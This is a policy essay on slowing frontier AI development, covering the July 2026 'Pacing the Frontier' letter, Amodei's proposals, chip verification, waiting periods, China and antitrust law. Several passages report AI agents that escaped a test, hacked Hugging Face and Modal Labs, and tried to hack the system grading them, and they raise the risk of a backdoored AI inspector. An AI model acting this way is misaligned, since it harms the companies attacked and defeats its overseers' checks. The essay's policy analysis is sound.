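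Developers can reduce this problem by treating an uninformative test as a failed one, much as OpenAI did when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its threshold. This gives them a reason to build better tests, but someone still has to judge how much doubt is acceptable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls given the current state of the science. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Outsiders can measure computing power more easily than danger, but a cap also holds back harmless research, and better algorithms let developers do more within it.

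### Agreement on practices without agreement on reasons

Rivals can also save time by leaving their deepest disagreements unsettled. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept the same practice for different reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights relied on such an agreement in 1948. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

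Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in their 2021 paper *Bridging the gap*. The paper focuses on two groups of researchers who often saw each other as competitors, one worried about harm AI already does and the other about much more capable future systems. Both groups could support outside audits, for example, without settling which danger is greater.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for the ability to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree with each other. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks that countries may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping and looks forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee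 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects these statements and includes the full text of the letter.

The weakness appears when the parties have to decide a case that their shared wording doesn't settle. Suppose companies slow down after an AI agent escapes from a test, and then fix the security flaw it used. People who signed because of the escape will want to resume, but those who signed because nobody can verify the aims of a more capable system will not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, objects to the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" for this reason, since readers may think of today's security failures when some signatories mean the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because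 fewer people would have signed a letter with plainer wording.

The method therefore works better for practices that need little further interpretation, such as reporting incidents or giving evaluators access, than for deciding when a slowdown should end.

### Incidents as a source of support

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The letter came out a week later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that he was talking to White House officials about the need for a slower pace.

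Dario Amodei changed his position more visibly. In January he told an audience in Davos that AI companies couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). In September he called for a slowdown, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's growing role in AI research.

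The break-in can't explain the whole shift. Anthropic had already asked on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and a week is very little time to agree on a text and collect 1,200 signatures. The incident probably drew attention and support to a proposal that people had already begun to prepare. Advocates who want to use a public shock need a specific rule ready, because the public may lose interest before they can draft one.

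Using incidents this way can also discourage companies from disclosing them, if each disclosure brings lawsuits and calls for restrictions. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and by waiving some penalties for those who promptly report unintentional violations. AI developers could report near misses under the same kind of arrangement while remaining fully liable for actual damage.

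### What outsiders can check

Rivals will agree sooner to a rule they can verify. The available methods differ a great deal in how ready they are.

| Method | What it can show | State at the end of 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | In use | Can't show what the chips compute |
| Records of chip production and sales | How many advanced chips a country should have | In use for export controls | Smuggling and secret production |
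| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is near its declared site | Early products | Many existing chips lack them |
| Evaluators inside companies | Whether staff follow promised procedures | In use at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised the same | Depends on the company's consent |
| Rerunning samples of recorded work | Whether chips did what their owner declared | Research | Needs complete and honest records |
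| Chips that enforce limits themselves | Whether a training run stays below an agreed size | Research | Needs new hardware that resists tampering |

A location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip returns a signed reply to a server within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip there had not been moved to Shenzhen, as long as nobody had extracted the chip's secret key.

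Checking what a chip computes is harder. Mowshowitz links to work from MIRI that finds a model's internal activations exactly reproducible, to the last bit, when the developer reports enough information. An inspector could then pick some recorded computations at random, rerun them and compare the results. If a share f of the records is false and the inspector reruns n of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

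1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, an inspector who checks 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The inspector doesn't need to rerun everything, but does need to know about every chip, because a developer could do forbidden work on chips it never declared. Inspectors therefore have to count the chips before they check how the chips are used.

MIRI's proposed treaty combines the two. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training, track AI chips and verify how they are used. People could keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. China's reluctance to give foreigners access to model weights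 would be another obstacle, at least until inspectors can check computations without copying the weights.

Evaluators inside companies can begin sooner because they need no new hardware. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving them ongoing access much like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The evaluators could observe training as well as test finished models.

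Bank supervision also shows that identifying a problem doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators without any power to act may likewise document a failure accurately but be unable to prevent it. Their record would still help regulators and rivals, who otherwise have to rely on what a company publishes about itself.

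### AI systems as mediators and inspectors

AI systems might also help people reach agreements. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, reported in *Science* on a language model that turned the opinions of a small group into a statement all its members could support. British participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But those participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. Faster drafting would have done little to help the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the Baruch Plan, because the lack of a good draft wasn't what kept them apart.

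Inspection is the more promising use. Two rivals could choose a model together, use it to check one side's confidential records on an isolated machine, and let it output only whether the records show a breach. They would then wipe the machine. This could ease the trade-off between transparency and security because the wiped machine, unlike a human inspector, would retain no trade secrets.

Both sides would need to be sure that nobody had put hidden instructions in the model or altered the machine, and no established method gives that assurance. An AI inspector might also pursue something other than its assigned task. Amodei notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that graded them. For now, AI systems are more useful for pointing human inspectors to suspicious records than for giving the verdict.

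### The letter and the essay

The July letter's only request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want the option to slow down later and are not asking anyone to do so now.

The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it. An early count he quotes found 546 from Anthropic, about 10% of the staff listed on LinkedIn, 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (2%). A larger share of senior people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Musk's company was absent. Organisers had concentrated on prominent employees, so the low percentages don't mean that everyone else disagreed, but they aren't evidence that most staff agreed either.

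Amodei's September essay goes further and asks for a slower pace. He doesn't want training to stop. His plan has three steps:

- Frontier developers admit evaluators with employee-like access.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

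Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slower AI race, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though he thought the details needed work (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Governments were much less willing to slow down. Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). European governments replied that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

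Amodei had not asked for a halt. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks such misunderstandings will continue because nobody has defined what pacing means in practice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he warns that opponents will keep attacking measures that supporters don't want, and that hurried policymakers may adopt a badly designed policy.

### A waiting period for new models

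On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a more specific proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general power to pace development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could use this general power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't suggest values for them.

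The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes a significantly more capable model. During that period, the developer could not use the model to improve later ones, except in safety work. The wait would give people time to study the model before the developer uses it to build a successor, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

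Lifland's group has estimated what such measures would achieve. It models two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

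The model estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is somewhat too low. Other research continues while the run waits. The model has wide uncertainty, and its estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers apply them consistently, but the results show that postponing one activity by six weeks need not postpone the danger by nearly as long.

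Anthropic's delay is still relevant evidence about norms. Amodei says no incident caused it, and it began while competitors were releasing new models. The company is therefore giving something up without an immediate accident of its own to explain it, unlike in most of the summer's pauses. But Anthropic had incidents earlier in the year, and Diario TI reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

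### What an extra year or two would buy

In his first essay, Amodei argues that slowing down would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and they used the time for alignment research. He also mentions public deliberation. How much norm-making would fit into that time depends on how close models are to those capabilities.

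Suppose it is three doublings of the time horizon away. At one doubling every four months, it would arrive in a year. To gain more time, developers would have to slow the doublings as follows.

| Time until the critical level | Doubling time | Historical process that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, with no slowdown | 4 months | DNA letter to Asilomar meeting (7 months) |
| 2 years | 8 months | DNA letter to US guidelines (23 months) |
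| 3 years | 12 months | First engineered bacteria to US guidelines |
| 9 years | 36 months | Fallout scandal to test ban treaty |
| 18 years | 72 months | Median wait for the six binding instruments |

Two extra years would be enough for only the fastest of those six instruments, and would not be enough for the EU's 44-month route to enforceable rules on general-purpose models. Capabilities would have to grow at a ninth of their present speed to allow time for a process as slow as the test ban.

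This way of counting understates how long AI norms will have had to form, because developers adopted their first safety frameworks in 2023. By the end of a three-year window, those norms would be about six years old. An extra year or two would help most with practices that developers already partly follow, such as testing and outside evaluation, but would do little for a treaty that governments have not begun to negotiate.

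The proposed measures would also fall short of the one to two years that Amodei hopes for, since a two-month delay is a twelfth to a sixth of that. He allows for longer waiting periods and additional limits, which would have to provide most of the delay.

### Rivals who do not join

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption that Chinese developers would keep their present speed. They are six or seven months behind and benefit from following closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and learn from published research. Without these advantages, they would be 13 or 14 months behind.

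If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the American lead might hardly change. Direct limits on American computing power or research would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to eliminate it.

This is a good reply to the fear that any slowdown would give up the lead, but it supports only a short slowdown. Even a 14-month lead is shorter than the two years at the upper end of Amodei's hopes. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no American lead could cover, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with Beijing.

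Amodei would protect the American lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. That makes it safer for American companies to slow down alone, but it gives Beijing a reason to see a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. A longer slowdown would need Beijing's consent. A government could try to resolve this by offering to relax some controls in return for verified limits, but it would then have to trust the verification more than its lead.

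Domestic rivals are a simpler problem, since a federal law could bind all of them. But investors may resist such a law, since about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

### Progress stored up for later

A slowdown can lose part of its value if researchers keep having ideas and companies keep buying chips while training stops, because AI could then advance unusually fast once training resumes. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume in a worse position.

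Suppose developers stop for 12 months and then progress at twice the old speed until they have caught up. A capability that would have arrived after 6 months arrives after 15, which is 9 months late. One due after 18 months arrives after 21, only 3 months late. After 24 months, capabilities are where they would have been without the pause, and people setting norms have had to respond to two years' worth of change in the second year.

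A waiting period is less prone to this because developers keep training and releasing models, but wait before using each one to help build the next. Limits on computing power for research also leave less to catch up on. Even in the example, people have more time to work on safety before each level of capability up to the 24-month mark, so the pause still helps if they use that time.

### Competition law

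Competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, expects a slowdown to raise many antitrust issues, and Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

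A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) nevertheless calls on frontier developers to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework at once, with independent verification. Such a request doesn't exempt companies from federal law.

AI companies can cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. Competitors may generally ask the government together for a rule that binds them all. Each can also adopt a policy independently, or hire the same auditor as its rivals. Common safety standards are easier to defend than an agreement to produce less. If companies wanted to agree on a limit to the pace of development, Congress could exempt them from antitrust law, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which protects some voluntary agreements that the government supervises. Supervision would also guard against companies using a safety agreement to keep prices high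 or newcomers out, which is the danger antitrust law is meant to prevent.

### Rules written too early or by the companies they bind

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes that complaint about Amodei's November proposal. He argues that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep new competitors out. He also thinks Amodei neglects the officials who would control the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page hostile to the plan.

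The proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so a firm like Argil would be exempt from its costs. But a start-up that reached the frontier would face requirements its competitors had helped design. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both features in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They weaken the charge of self-interest, because a company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite.

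Early rules can also make a mistake hard to undo. If Congress had written a waiting period for AI research into law in 2023, it might have chosen a definition that made no sense for the agents of 2026. Letting an agency revise thresholds avoids this, but it increases the official discretion that worries Le Pogam. Congress could let the agency tighten or loosen the rules within set limits, require it to publish its reasons, and have the law expire after a few years unless legislators renew it. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial precedent, since its members can speed up existing cuts without negotiating a new treaty.

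### Which measures have to come first

Several of these proposals can't work until others are in place.

| Measure | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Incident reports between governments | A shared definition of "incident", and developers who detect their own accidents quickly |
| Pauses at a capability threshold | Tests that still measure the threshold, and outsiders who can run them |
| A waiting period for new models | Evaluators who can see which models a company uses for research, and a law that binds its rivals |
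| A joint slowdown by American companies | Protection under competition law |
| A US-China limit on training | A count of advanced chips and a way to check their use |
| AI systems as inspectors | A model and a machine that both sides trust |

Threshold pauses and waiting periods both depend on outsiders who can see inside a company, so admitting evaluators is a useful early step. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says he expects voluntary standards to work better once evaluators are in place. Evaluators can also start before Congress acts, although a company could dismiss them until a law guarantees their access.

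Counting chips is harder to postpone, because a chip that a company buys before the count begins may be very hard to find later, and the number in circulation grows every month. Governments that think they might want a treaty in 2029 therefore have a reason to register chips now, even if they oppose any slowdown today.
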